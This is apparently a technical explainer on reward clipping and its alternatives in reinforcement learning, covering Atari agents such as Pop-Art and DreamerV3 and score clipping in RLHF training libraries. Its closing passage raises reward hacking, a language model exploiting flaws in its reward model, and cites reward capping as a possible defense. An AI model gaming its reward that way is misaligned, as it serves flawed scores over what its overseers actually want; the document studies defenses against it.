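This can hurt the agent trained on unclipped rewards, as an invented example shows. Suppose that rushing the mothership brings 3,000 points at once and leads to a harder level, where the agent earns 100 points every ten actions. Staying put brings 100 points every five actions. At this discount factor, a steady reward of 1 per action is worth about 100. Rushing is therefore worth about 3,000 + 1,000 = 4,000 and staying about 2,000, so the agent with unclipped rewards should learn to rush. But staying overtakes rushing in total points after 300 actions, or 20 seconds. After ten minutes, the agent that stays has 180,000 points and the agent that rushed has 93,000.

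Clipping reverses the choice. The mothership's 3,000 points become 1, as does the reward for each hit, so rushing is worth about 1 + 10 = 11 and staying about 20. The clipped agent stays and scores almost twice as much, even though it has the same short horizon and a less accurate reward. Clipping shrinks the large immediate reward that would otherwise lead a short-sighted agent to rush. In Time Pilot, the distortions from the short horizon and the clipped reward seem to have partly canceled out.

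The explanation is plausible but untested. One conference reviewer of the paper by van Hasselt and colleagues objected that a discount factor of 0.99 is high and does not seem short-sighted. That is true for a task that ends after a hundred steps, but 0.99 is low for a game that can last 27,000. Another reviewer wanted to see the discount factor tuned, which would have been the natural test. The explanation would look much stronger if an agent with unclipped rewards and a longer horizon stopped rushing the mothership.

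No single discount factor suits every game, so lengthening the horizon is not a simple fix. When Hessel and colleagues removed discounting, their agent performed very poorly overall, although it did unusually well on a few games such as Bowling. They also trained agents that adjusted their own discount factors during training. In Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham, the horizon grew to almost 1,000 steps or beyond, about ten times the horizon that a discount factor of 0.99 implies. In Surround and Double Dunk, the discount factor fell. Removing clipping can therefore expose a poor choice of discount factor that clipping had hidden.

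## What was proposed to replace clipping in games, and how well did it work?

Clipping keeps updates small by changing the rewards, so the agent may learn the wrong policy. Later researchers, many of them at DeepMind, looked for ways to keep updates small without clipping. Some measured the size of the learning targets during training and rescaled them. Others passed rewards or values through a fixed function that shrinks large numbers.

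### How Pop-Art works

van Hasselt and colleagues introduced Pop-Art in the same 2016 paper that measured gradients with and without clipping. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

The rescaling part keeps running statistics of the learning targets. In Q-learning, a target Y is the reward, here unclipped, plus the discounted value of the next state. Each time a target arrives, the code updates a running mean μ and a running second moment ν, which is an average of the squared targets:

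μ_new = (1 − β)μ + βY

ν_new = (1 − β)ν + βY²

The step size β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the statistics follow new data. The standard deviation is σ = √(ν − μ²). The network learns to predict the normalized target (Y − μ)/σ, and the code converts its prediction g(x) back into game points with f(x) = σ · g(x) + μ.

Rescaling alone would cause a new problem. Every change in μ or σ would shift the converted estimates for all states, including states whose estimates were already right. The output-preserving part of Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer, which computes g(x) = w · h(x) + b from the learned features h(x). Whenever the statistics change, the code also sets

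w_new = (σ / σ_new) · w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

With these values, σ_new(w_new · h + b_new) + μ_new equals σ(w · h + b) + μ, the old estimate.

For example, if μ = 10 and σ = 20, then ν = 500. With β = 0.1, a target of 100 changes the mean to 9 + 10 = 19, the second moment to 450 + 1,000 = 1,450, and the standard deviation to √(1,450 − 361) = 33. If the last layer has a single feature with w = 3.3 and b = −1.2, the adjustment changes these to w = 2 and b = −1. The table shows the estimates, in game points, for two states.

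| Feature value | Estimate before the update | New statistics, old last layer | New statistics, adjusted last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 33.85 | 19 |
| 1 | 52 | 88.3 | 52 |

The network learns from the new target only after that. If the target belongs to the state whose estimate is 52, the error is 48 game points. In normalized units, the target is 81/33 = 2.45 and the estimate is 1, so the network trains on an error of 1.45.

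Subtracting the mean from each reward can change the best policy when episodes vary in length, as in the maze example above. Pop-Art avoids this by subtracting the mean from the target and adding it back when it converts the prediction, so the agent still compares actions by their expected score in the game.

Pop-Art also addresses the problem in the lower layers, where doubling the scale of the targets can quadruple the updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that, under plain gradient descent, Pop-Art produces the same estimates as ordinary training that divides the updates to all lower layers by σ². The last layer's weights can still grow with the targets.

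### A limit on the size of normalized targets

Clipping guarantees that no reward exceeds 1, however large the points in a game. Pop-Art has a looser guarantee of the same kind. Suppose a new target lies a distance d from the old mean. The mean moves toward the target by βd, which leaves a distance of (1 − β)d. The same target also raises the variance to at least β(1 − β)d². Dividing the distance by the standard deviation shows that a normalized target can never be further from zero than

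√((1 − β) / β)

The distance d cancels, so the limit doesn't depend on the targets' size or distribution. It is 3 for β = 0.1 and just under 100 for β = 0.0001. After a long run of zeros, a target of 1 and a target of 1,000,000 would both be normalized to 99.995 with the smaller step size. The guarantee depends on updating the statistics before the network learns from the target, so that σ has already grown when a huge target is normalized.

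A larger β limits the normalized targets to a narrower range but distorts them. With β = 0.5, every normalized target falls between −1 and 1, but each one so strongly affects the mean and standard deviation used to normalize it that normally distributed targets no longer look normal after rescaling. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggested dividing by an extra constant to make the targets smaller.

They also tested the two parts of Pop-Art separately on their toy problem with rare large numbers. Rescaling allowed a learning rate ten times higher than plain gradient descent could use. But without the adjustment to the last layer, the error jumped after each large number, because the new statistics spoiled the estimates for ordinary numbers. Rescaling alone therefore worked best with a very small β of 0.0001, while full Pop-Art worked best with a β of about 0.3 and had much lower error.

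### Double DQN on 57 games

For the main test, van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN with Pop-Art and unclipped rewards on 57 Atari games, using the same settings for every game. They aimed to remove clipping without losing performance rather than to set record scores. They trained for 200 million frames per game, then tested the best agent in each game over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. To compare games, they scaled scores so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

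Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was +0.4%. Scores on individual games rose or fell by large amounts, as a selection of the raw scores shows.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
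| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Wizard of Wor | 564 | 4,757 | 7,492 | 483 |

van Hasselt and colleagues also reported a mean difference of +34%, which deserves little weight. In Video Pinball, the human tester beat random play by only 1,411 points, while the Pop-Art agent scored about 253,700 points less than the clipped one. By the formula in the paper's appendix, that is a loss of about 18,000%, and the gains in the other games are too small to make up for it. The reported mean must therefore come from a different calculation from the one the appendix describes. The median and the count of games are safer guides, and both point to a draw.

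The losses in Star Gunner and Wizard of Wor are more worrying than the one in Video Pinball, because the agent did worse than random play in both games. It also did worse in Chopper Command, scoring 775 against 811 for random play. In Time Pilot, a change in strategy explains why unclipped rewards brought a lower score, but an agent that pursues large rewards competently should at least beat random play. The scores below random play therefore look like failures to learn. The paper doesn't investigate them, so they could come from Pop-Art, noisier learning signals or an unlucky training run.

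The comparison is also imperfect because the clipped agent's scores come from an earlier paper and the Pop-Art agent dropped error clipping as well as reward clipping. The result is good evidence that an agent can do without reward clipping on Atari with little overall loss in score. It doesn't show that training on unclipped rewards raises scores in general, and clipping did better overall in the 2019 actor-critic experiments described above.

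### One network for all 57 games

Pop-Art had a much clearer advantage when a single network had to learn every game. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) started from IMPALA, a DeepMind actor-critic agent that learns from many copies of its environments at once. Games with large returns produce large updates, so they dominate a shared network. Clipping reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, because returns also depend on how often a game gives rewards and how well the agent already plays.

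The multi-task version of PopArt keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for each game. The value network has 57 outputs, one per game, and training on a game adjusts only that game's output. All games share one policy, so the agent has to work out from the screen which game it is playing. The code also divides the policy's learning signal for each game by that game's standard deviation. This evens out the games' influence on the shared network but doesn't change which actions are better within a game.

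The statistics had to differ widely between games. During training with unclipped rewards, the running mean went above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never above 15 in Bowling. The table gives the median human-normalized scores across the 57 games. The test games started either after random play or from positions that human players had reached.

| Agent | Clipped, random starts | Clipped, human starts | Unclipped, random starts | Unclipped, human starts |
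|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 28.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 101.5% | 107.0% | 93.7% |

Without clipping or Pop-Art, the agent learned nothing in at least half of the games. Clipping the rewards made little difference when the agent used Pop-Art. Hessel and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the 57 value outputs, which make the network slightly larger. An agent with the extra outputs but no normalization did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the gain came from the normalization.

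This is stronger evidence than the 2016 test, because all the agents had the same architecture and the same automatic tuning. It supports Pop-Art mainly as a way of balancing tasks, because Pop-Art almost doubled the median score even with clipped rewards, and switching to unclipped rewards lowered it by a few points. In 30 three-dimensional tasks from DeepMind Lab, Pop-Art raised the mean score on the training tasks from 60.6% to 73.5%.

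### Taking the logarithm of each reward

A simpler approach is to shrink large rewards without making them equal. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) describes an agent that first learns from recordings of human players and then from its own play. The humans had played for real points, so clipped rewards would have given the agent a different goal from the people it was learning from. In Private Eye, a clipped agent has no reason to prefer a reward of 25,000 to a reward of 10. The researchers therefore replaced each reward r with

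sign(r) · log(1 + |r|)

Taking the natural logarithm of one plus the reward turns 10 into 2.4 and 25,000 into 10.1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost can be worth 1,600, which becomes 7.4. That ghost is worth 160 pellets in the game, one pellet after clipping and about three after taking logarithms.

The agent can now tell a ghost from a pellet, but its objective is still wrong because it adds up logarithms instead of points. Four pellets total 9.6 and the ghost only 7.4, so this objective would favor collecting 40 points over 1,600. Large losses also shrink, although less than under clipping. The plan with three rewards of 1 and one of −100 looks good after clipping, but its logarithms total 2.1 − 4.6 = −2.5, so it correctly looks bad. With seven rewards of 1 before the loss, however, the total is positive.

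### Transforming values instead of rewards

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, moved the transformation from the rewards to the action values. They chose a function that grows roughly like a square root:

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

The network learns h(Q) instead of Q. To build a learning target, the code takes the network's estimate for the next state, applies the inverse function h⁻¹ to get back to game points, discounts it, adds the unclipped reward and applies h to the result:

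target = h( r + γ · h⁻¹( max Q_h(s′, a′) ) )

Here Q_h is the network's estimate on the compressed scale. Suppose the agent is about to eat a pellet worth 10, the true value of the next state is 90, and γ is 1. The network's output for the next state is h(90) = 9.4. The inverse of h turns this back into 90, adding the reward gives 100, and the target is h(100) = 10.0. Because the reward is added in game points, ten pellets count as 100 points even though the network's outputs are compressed.

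Taking logarithms of rewards goes wrong because the sum of ten rewards' logarithms is much larger than the logarithm of their sum. The table compares the methods on a choice between ten pellets and one ghost, ignoring discounting. Its last row applies the logarithm to the value instead of the reward.

| Method | One pellet | Ten pellets | One ghost | The agent should choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
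| Raw rewards | 10 | 100 | 1,600 | the ghost |
| Clipped rewards | 1 | 10 | 1 | the pellets |
| Logarithm of each reward | 2.4 | 24.0 | 7.4 | the pellets |
| Square-root-like transform of the value | 2.4 | 10.0 | 55.0 | the ghost |
| Logarithm of the value | 2.4 | 4.6 | 7.4 | the ghost |

The two logarithm rows use the same formula but lead to opposite choices. Because h always increases, applying it to the total value of each action cannot change which action is highest. Pohlen and colleagues proved that if nothing in the environment is random, learning with the transformed target converges to h applied to the optimal action values, and so gives an optimal policy.

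The guarantee fails when outcomes are random, because the network then learns the average of the compressed outcomes. Suppose one action always earns 40 points and another earns either 100 points or nothing, with equal probability. The gamble is worth 50 points on average, but h(40) is 5.8, while the average of h(100) and h(0) is 5.0, so the agent prefers the sure 40. A ceiling on rewards produces the same bias toward caution. The bias is milder here because a large enough prize can still make the agent choose the gamble, which no prize can do under a ceiling.

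Pohlen and colleagues also proved that learning settles on a single solution in random environments, but only for discount factors below about 0.02. They used 0.999, which is outside that range, and left this case to later work.

Their agent combined the transform with human demonstrations and an extra loss that kept learning stable at the high discount factor. It beat an average human player on 40 of 42 games, with unclipped rewards and the same settings for every game. They then removed the parts one at a time on six games to measure what each contributed. Without the transform, the agent remained stable but scored significantly worse. It also scored significantly worse when they replaced the transform with Pop-Art. They suggested this was because the human demonstrations put very large rewards into the training data from the start, before Pop-Art's statistics had adapted. That fits the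 limit above, since at a small β the first large target can still be up to 100 standard deviations from the mean.

These tests compared the transform only with other ways of handling unclipped rewards, so they don't show that it works better than clipping. Other researchers still adopted it, including in DeepMind's R2D2 and MuZero agents and in *Agent57* (2020), which scored above the standard human benchmark on Atari.

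### DreamerV3 and the symlog function

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, presented DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practices inside that model. It had to predict rewards and returns in more than 150 tasks with the same settings, from robot control to Minecraft. They used the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

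DreamerV3 uses the same formula that *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* applied to rewards, but applies it to what the networks predict. An inverse function, symexp, converts the predictions back to their original scale before the agent uses them. The formula barely changes numbers near zero, so it has little effect on tasks with small rewards. Hafner and colleagues argued that, unlike clipping, this method doesn't cut off large targets, and that it doesn't need running statistics, which make the learning problem shift during training.

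If the network learned the average symlog of each target, random outcomes would cause a worse bias than they do with the square-root-like transform. For example, if a target is equally likely to be 100 or 0, the average symlog is 2.3, which converts back to about 9 instead of the true average of 50. Because rewards and returns are often random, DreamerV3 predicts them by spreading probability over a fixed list of values, which are close together near zero and increasingly far apart for larger numbers. The prediction is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities.

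The method turns each target number into a pair of weights on the two nearest values in the list. If those are 20 and 60, a target of 30 becomes a weight of 0.75 on 20 and 0.25 on 60, since 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30. The method averages in ordinary units, so it correctly values the even chance of 100 or nothing at 50. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so a target of a million produces no larger gradient than a target of 1. The method therefore controls the size of updates without the bias toward caution.

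The policy learns from returns in ordinary units, so it needs its own protection against large numbers. DreamerV3 divides returns by a running estimate of the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when the gap is larger than 1. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme returns from shrinking all the others. When rewards are rare, dividing by the standard deviation would magnify noise because it is close to zero. The lower limit of 1 avoids this problem.

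Hafner and colleagues reported that DreamerV3 beat MuZero on the 57 Atari games with much less computing power. When they removed its stabilizing techniques one by one on 14 tasks, they found that each technique helped on average. Part of the world model's training loss contributed most, followed by return normalization and the method for predicting rewards and returns. This ranking combines all 14 tasks, so it is weak evidence about Atari in particular. The Atari scores are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of any one technique.

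### DreamerV3's techniques in PPO

The PPO experiments by Sullivan and colleagues, described above, also show which of these techniques help an agent without a world model. The team added five of the techniques to PPO, separately and together, with three training runs per game in each Atari setting.

With clipping, adding all the techniques to PPO made little difference, and adding them one at a time left performance the same or slightly worse. Without clipping, the full set brought PPO to slightly below its clipped performance. Nearly all of that gain came from symlog, which greatly improved the unclipped agent when added alone. Symlog was also the only technique whose removal from the full set hurt performance on Atari.

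Spreading the value prediction over a list of fixed values, which helped DreamerV3, hurt PPO. Without symlog, this method also requires choosing the list's range in advance, which clipping does not. The PPO experiments used −15,000 to 15,000 for unclipped Atari games, to cover the values that came up in training. When they combined the method with symlog, they spaced the values evenly on the symlog scale, so this version probably kept some of the bias that DreamerV3's current method avoids.

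Sullivan and colleagues called clipping "a simple and strong baseline that is hard to beat". They tuned the modified agent's settings by hand and with an automatic search and found no improvement, so poor tuning is less likely to explain the result. They cautioned that their result may not carry over to DreamerV3 itself. On the DeepMind Control Suite, where rewards are already small, the techniques made PPO worse.

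### What Atari agents do now

There is too little evidence about current practice to tell how many Atari agents still clip rewards. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as a representative world-model agent and lists symlog targets among the choices that keep its training stable. Symlog targets reduce the need for clipping, but an agent that uses them may still clip rewards first. Clipping also makes no difference in Pong, the game the paper studies.

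Castro's 2025 paper still treats clipped rewards as a feature of Atari training that researchers need to account for. Many agents without a world model probably still clip rewards, since common Atari code does so by default and no alternative did better in the PPO test. A survey of the reward settings in recently published Atari code would show directly how common clipping still is.

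## How are reward model scores clipped when language models are trained?

A game agent collects many rewards in an episode, and the Atari code clips each one. A language model usually gets a single score for a whole response, so clipping that score clips the entire return. Having only one score avoids the main distortion that clipping causes in games. However, the clip range is harder to set because reward model scores have no fixed zero point.

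### One score at the end

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI experiment that trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Their reward model outputs a number at every token, but the training code uses only the one at the end-of-text token, because the preference loss trained the model only at that position. The numbers at other tokens were almost always negative and aren't valid scores, so a summary without an end-of-text token has no valid score. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's code gave such summaries a constant score of −1.

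In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping can make five pellets worth more than a ghost because the clipped rewards add up. This doesn't happen with a language model, which can't collect five small scores instead of one large one. With a ceiling of 5, responses that score 3 and 4 keep their scores. Scores of 8 and 12 both become 5, so training no longer favors the response that scored 12, but clipping never ranks a lower-scoring response above a higher-scoring one.

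Clipping's bias toward caution also weakens with a reward model, because the model gives the same response the same score every time. The bias remains when the language model can't predict how an attempt will turn out, so a ceiling on scores can still steer training away from ambitious answers that could score very high or very low.

Tasks with several rewards per attempt are an exception. The *RL Training Guide* for OpenRLHF, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a multi-turn mode in which a model acts, receives feedback and acts again, and each step can bring its own reward. If a developer clips those rewards before adding them up, the model again has an incentive to collect many small rewards.

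### Scores without a fixed zero

A reward model trained on preference pairs uses the difference between two responses' scores to predict which one people prefer. If one response scores d points more than the other, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 73% for a difference of 1 point and 99.3% for a difference of 5.

The scores have no fixed zero point, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the reward model's training loss. Each training pair compares two responses to the same prompt, so the constant can even differ between prompts. Typical responses to one prompt could score around 8 while equally good responses to another score around −2. A fixed ceiling of 5 would then reduce the typical scores for the first prompt to 5 and leave those for the second unchanged.

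Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on the same data, with four random seeds for each size. The results show how much the zero point can move. The table gives averages over the seeds on the validation data. The last two columns are estimates that assume normally distributed scores.

| Reward model size | Mean score | Standard deviation | Share of scores above 5 | Share above 10 |
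|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.1 | 1.7 | 4% | almost none |
| 2.8 billion | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.1% | almost none |
| 6.9 billion | 4.8 | 1.9 | 45% | 0.3% |

A ceiling of 5 would barely affect the middle model but would clip almost half of the largest model's scores. The effect of a ceiling also depends on the random seed. Among the four 2.8-billion-parameter models, the mean score varied with a standard deviation of 2.4, while the spread of scores varied by only 0.2. This is expected if the loss fixes the differences between scores but not their zero point.

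The same paper lists a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's scores for several summaries of one post. The table shows what four of those scores would become under three clip ranges.

| Summary written by | Score | −1 to 1 | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before any fine-tuning | −6.7 | −1 | −5 | −6.7 |
| Model trained to imitate human summaries | −3.4 | −1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| A person | −1.7 | −1 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
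| Model trained with PPO | 2.9 | 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Clipping to the Atari range of −1 to 1 would score the human summary no higher than the untrained model's rambling. The effect of giving unfinished summaries a constant score of −1 also depends on the zero point. On this scale, an unfinished summary would score higher than the one a person wrote.

In its 2020 summarization work, OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the reward model's scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Huang and colleagues did the same by setting a constant in the reward model's last layer. With this shift, a ceiling of 5 would be five points above the average score of the human summaries. But the shift is the same for every prompt, so it can't correct offsets between prompts.

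An earlier OpenAI codebase, from 2019, also had a function that "whitened" rewards within each small batch by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and adding the mean back. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, a reward of 8 becomes (8 − 4)/2 + 4 = 6. Huang and colleagues treated this step as optional. When they tried it, their models wrote shorter summaries that the judge, another language model, preferred less often.

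OpenAI's summarization pipeline probably didn't clip reward model scores. Huang and colleagues list PPO settings that closely follow OpenAI's, apart from the learning rate, and these settings limit the policy ratio and the value estimates but not the score.

### From the raw score to the policy update

Suppose a reward model gives a response a raw score of 12, and recent scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The training code may first normalize the score to (12 − 1)/2 = 5.5. Clipping to between −5 and 5 then lowers it to 5.

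PPO code then applies the KL penalty, usually token by token, so each token receives its own small reward or penalty, and the last token also receives the score. If the differences in log-probability between the trained model and the reference model are 4, 3, 2 and 1 for a response's four tokens, they total 10, and a penalty weight of 0.1 takes 1 point off the whole response.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
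|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Clipped score | | | | 5 |
| Reward | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 4.9 |
| Return from this token on | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Value estimate (assumed) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Advantage | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The advantage in the last row is the return minus the value network's estimate. This is correct when there is no discounting and the code uses full returns, both of which are defaults in OpenRLHF. Many PPO programs then whiten the advantages across the batch and clip the probability ratio in the policy update.

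Without normalization or clipping, the return from the first token would be 11 and its advantage 8.5. The gap between the two versions shrinks over time because the value network learns to predict high scores where they are common, but a single unexpected outlier still has its full effect.

Huang and colleagues initialized the value network as a copy of the reward model, which makes early training steadier. But if the training code also clips or normalizes the score, the copy still begins by predicting raw scores. For a prompt where raw scores are typically 12 and the clipped score is at most 5, the network initially predicts about 12, so every response appears worse than expected until the network adapts. OpenRLHF has a setting that freezes the policy for a number of updates while the value network warms up, which should reduce this problem.

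### Why the KL penalty stays outside the range

The reward function in DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's training code for chatbots, computes a penalty for every token, clips the reward model score to a symmetric range, and then adds the clipped score to the last token's penalty. It does not clip the sum. A GitHub user, CZH-THU, reproduced the function in *Compute_rewards in PPO* to dispute how it adds the score to the last token.

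This order has a large effect when a score is inflated. The table shows the effect for a score of 12 and a clip range of −5 to 5 at different total KL penalties.

| KL penalty | Clip the score, then subtract the penalty | Subtract the penalty, then clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | −1 | 5 |
| 12 | −7 | 0 |
| 20 | −15 | −5 |

In the last column, the excess score offsets the penalty, so the model can move away from the reference model until the penalty reaches 7 and still receive the maximum reward. Once the penalty passes 17, the reward is at its floor and a larger penalty no longer lowers it. If the code clips the score before subtracting the penalty, each point of penalty lowers the reward by a full point.

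*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the trained model's output from straying far from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Clipping the total of score and penalty would weaken that restraint where the scores are highest.

The combined reward has no fixed upper limit either. A true KL divergence is never negative, but the code estimates it from one sampled response, and that estimate can be negative. For example, if the trained model gives a response a log-probability of −50 and the reference model gives it −40, the estimate is −10. With a KL weight of 0.1, this adds 1 point to the reward, so a response with a clipped score of 5 would receive 6.

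How strongly the penalty restrains a model depends on its weight. Two of the smallest models that Huang and colleagues trained with PPO drifted to KL values of around 50 and 85. With their weight of 0.05, the penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points, and both models still earned a higher total reward than the others of that size. At OpenRLHF's default weight of 0.01, it would have subtracted 0.5 and 0.85. Some programs adjust the weight during training. An adaptive controller in verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, raises the weight whenever the measured KL divergence exceeds a target, so the penalty can grow even if the divergence stays the same.

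Other setups put the KL term in the training loss instead of the reward, so clipping the reward doesn't clip the KL term. OpenRLHF supports both forms. An older default configuration of verl leaves the loss term off but marks it for use with GRPO, described below.

### What the training libraries do by default

The libraries disagree about whether to clip scores at all.

| Library | Does it clip scores? | Default range | Order of operations |
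|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | Yes | Symmetric, set by one parameter | Clip the score, then add it to the unclipped KL term |
| OpenRLHF 0.10.2 | Yes | −10 to 10 | Clip before computing the advantage; normalization is optional; KL is a reward penalty or a loss term |
| TRL 0.11.0 (older) | Optional | Off | Combine the score with the KL penalty; scaling and normalization are optional |
| TRL (current) | No setting for it | None | Subtract the KL penalty from the score; reward whitening is optional |
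| verl, GRPO function | No | None | Normalize within each group of responses; KL is usually a loss term |

OpenRLHF's default range is so wide that, applied to raw scores, it would clip only about 0.3% of the validation scores from the largest reward model in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The range can be even wider in effect when a developer runs the reward model on a separate server and turns on normalization there, because the training code then receives normalized scores and a limit of 10 means ten standard deviations. The default mainly guards against extreme outliers, much as the reward limit does in PPO code for simulated robots.

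Reward clipping has no effect for many current users. The guide's main example trains a model on math problems, and its sample reward function gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Clipping to between −10 and 10 leaves these rewards unchanged. According to OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, version 0.10.2 removed several dead or duplicate options but kept reward clipping under a new name.

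The *PPO Trainer* documentation for version 0.11.0 of TRL, the reinforcement learning library of the AI company Hugging Face, lists options for clipping, scaling and normalizing scores, all off by default. The current documentation has no option for clipping scores. Hugging Face based the newer trainer on Huang and colleagues' work, and probably removed the option because their recipe doesn't include it. The sample log in the documentation shows two summaries with scores of 3.9 and 6.8, so a ceiling of 5 would change ordinary scores as well as extreme ones.

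TRL's current settings still include "cliprange", which defaults to 0.2 and controls PPO's ratio clipping, not reward clipping.

### Scoring responses against each other

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without a value network. The language model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others. verl's code adds up the rewards for each response, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

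A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 0.000001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. Because the code subtracts the group's mean, an offset that a reward model adds to every response to one prompt cancels out. A global shift like OpenAI's can't remove such an offset.

Suppose four responses to a prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 20, and the last score is inflated. The group's mean is 6.5 and its standard deviation is 9.04. The advantages are −0.61, −0.50, −0.39 and 1.49. If the code first clips the scores at 5, the advantages become −1.02, −0.44, 0.15 and 1.32. (verl divides the squared deviations by 3, one less than the group size. Dividing by 4 gives −0.70, −0.57, −0.45 and 1.72 without clipping, and −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52 with it.)

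The inflated response has the highest advantage either way, and clipping lowers it only from 1.49 to 1.32. Clipping affects the other three more. Without it, they all have similar negative advantages, so the model learns almost nothing about which of them is better. With clipping, the gap between the responses that scored 1 and 3 grows from 0.22 to 1.17, and training encourages the one that scored 3.

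Clipping does so little to the winner because group normalization already limits it. With n responses, no advantage can exceed

(n − 1) / √n

which is 1.5 for four responses. An outlier of 20 already comes close to that limit, and an outlier of a million would barely add to it. Pop-Art limits its normalized targets in a similar way. A developer who clips after group normalization, at a limit of 5, changes nothing unless the group has at least 27 responses.

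Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences between scores. Scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 lead to the same advantages as scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30. This can cause problems when scores are clipped. If four responses score 4.99, 8, 12 and 20, a ceiling of 5 turns the scores into 4.99, 5, 5 and 5. The first response then gets an advantage of −1.5, the lowest possible in a group of four, for falling 0.01 short of the ceiling. The others all get 0.5, although their raw scores range from 8 to 20. If all four scores exceed the ceiling, they become equal and every advantage is 0.

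### Normalizing within a group or across the batch

The REINFORCE++-baseline method also subtracts the group's mean, but verl's code then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This preserves differences in scale between prompts, but also lets an outlier on one prompt affect the others. The table adds a second prompt, B, whose responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and assumes that all eight responses are long and of equal length.

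| Prompt | Score | Group normalization | Group, clipped at 5 | Batch normalization | Batch, clipped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.61 | −1.02 | −0.98 | −1.33 |
| A | 2 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.80 | −0.57 |
| A | 3 | −0.39 | 0.15 | −0.63 | 0.19 |
| A | 20 | 1.49 | 1.32 | 2.41 | 1.72 |
| B | 1 | −1.16 | −1.16 | −0.27 | −1.14 |
| B | 2 | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.09 | −0.38 |
| B | 3 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
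| B | 4 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.27 | 1.14 |

The outlier on prompt A has no effect on prompt B with group normalization, but with batch normalization it shrinks every advantage on prompt B to less than a quarter of its size. Clipping restores those advantages almost completely. PPO code that whitens advantages across the batch can have the same problem. A larger batch reduces the effect of a single outlier, but an outlier of 200 would need a much larger batch than one of 20.

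Clipping matters most for methods that never divide by a standard deviation. RLOO, another method in verl, sets each response's advantage to its score minus the average of the other responses' scores. For prompt A, the inflated response has an advantage of 20 − 2 = 18, and clipping scores at 5 reduces this to 3. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without the division, gives the same response an advantage of 13.5 without clipping and 2.25 with it. Any later rescaling of the advantages would reduce the differences that clipping makes.

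OpenRLHF's guide recommends REINFORCE++-baseline for reasoning tasks, describing it as robust to the scale of rewards, and suggests Dr. GRPO for cases where dividing by each group's standard deviation hurts. It gives no measurements to support either recommendation. In reasoning tasks with rewards of 0 and 1, there are no outliers to contain, so the choice mostly affects how heavily to weight prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. With group normalization over eight responses, a wrong response gets an advantage of −2.47 if the other seven are correct and −0.94 if only four are.

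If a developer adds a small bonus for correct formatting to a reward model score, a few large scores can outweigh the bonus. GDPO, which verl also implements, normalizes each part of the reward separately within the group before adding the parts together. An outlier can still distort the comparison of scores within its own part, but it can't outweigh the formatting bonus. Clipping the score before adding the bonus would protect the bonus less reliably, because the result would depend on the size of the clip range relative to the bonus.

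## Can a cap on scores stop a model from exploiting errors in the reward model?

The training libraries that clip scores do so mainly to keep rare outliers from disrupting training. A cap might also keep the language model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, because scores above the cap earn no extra reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed "reward capping" among possible defenses against reward hacking and suggested that it might be enough in some cases.

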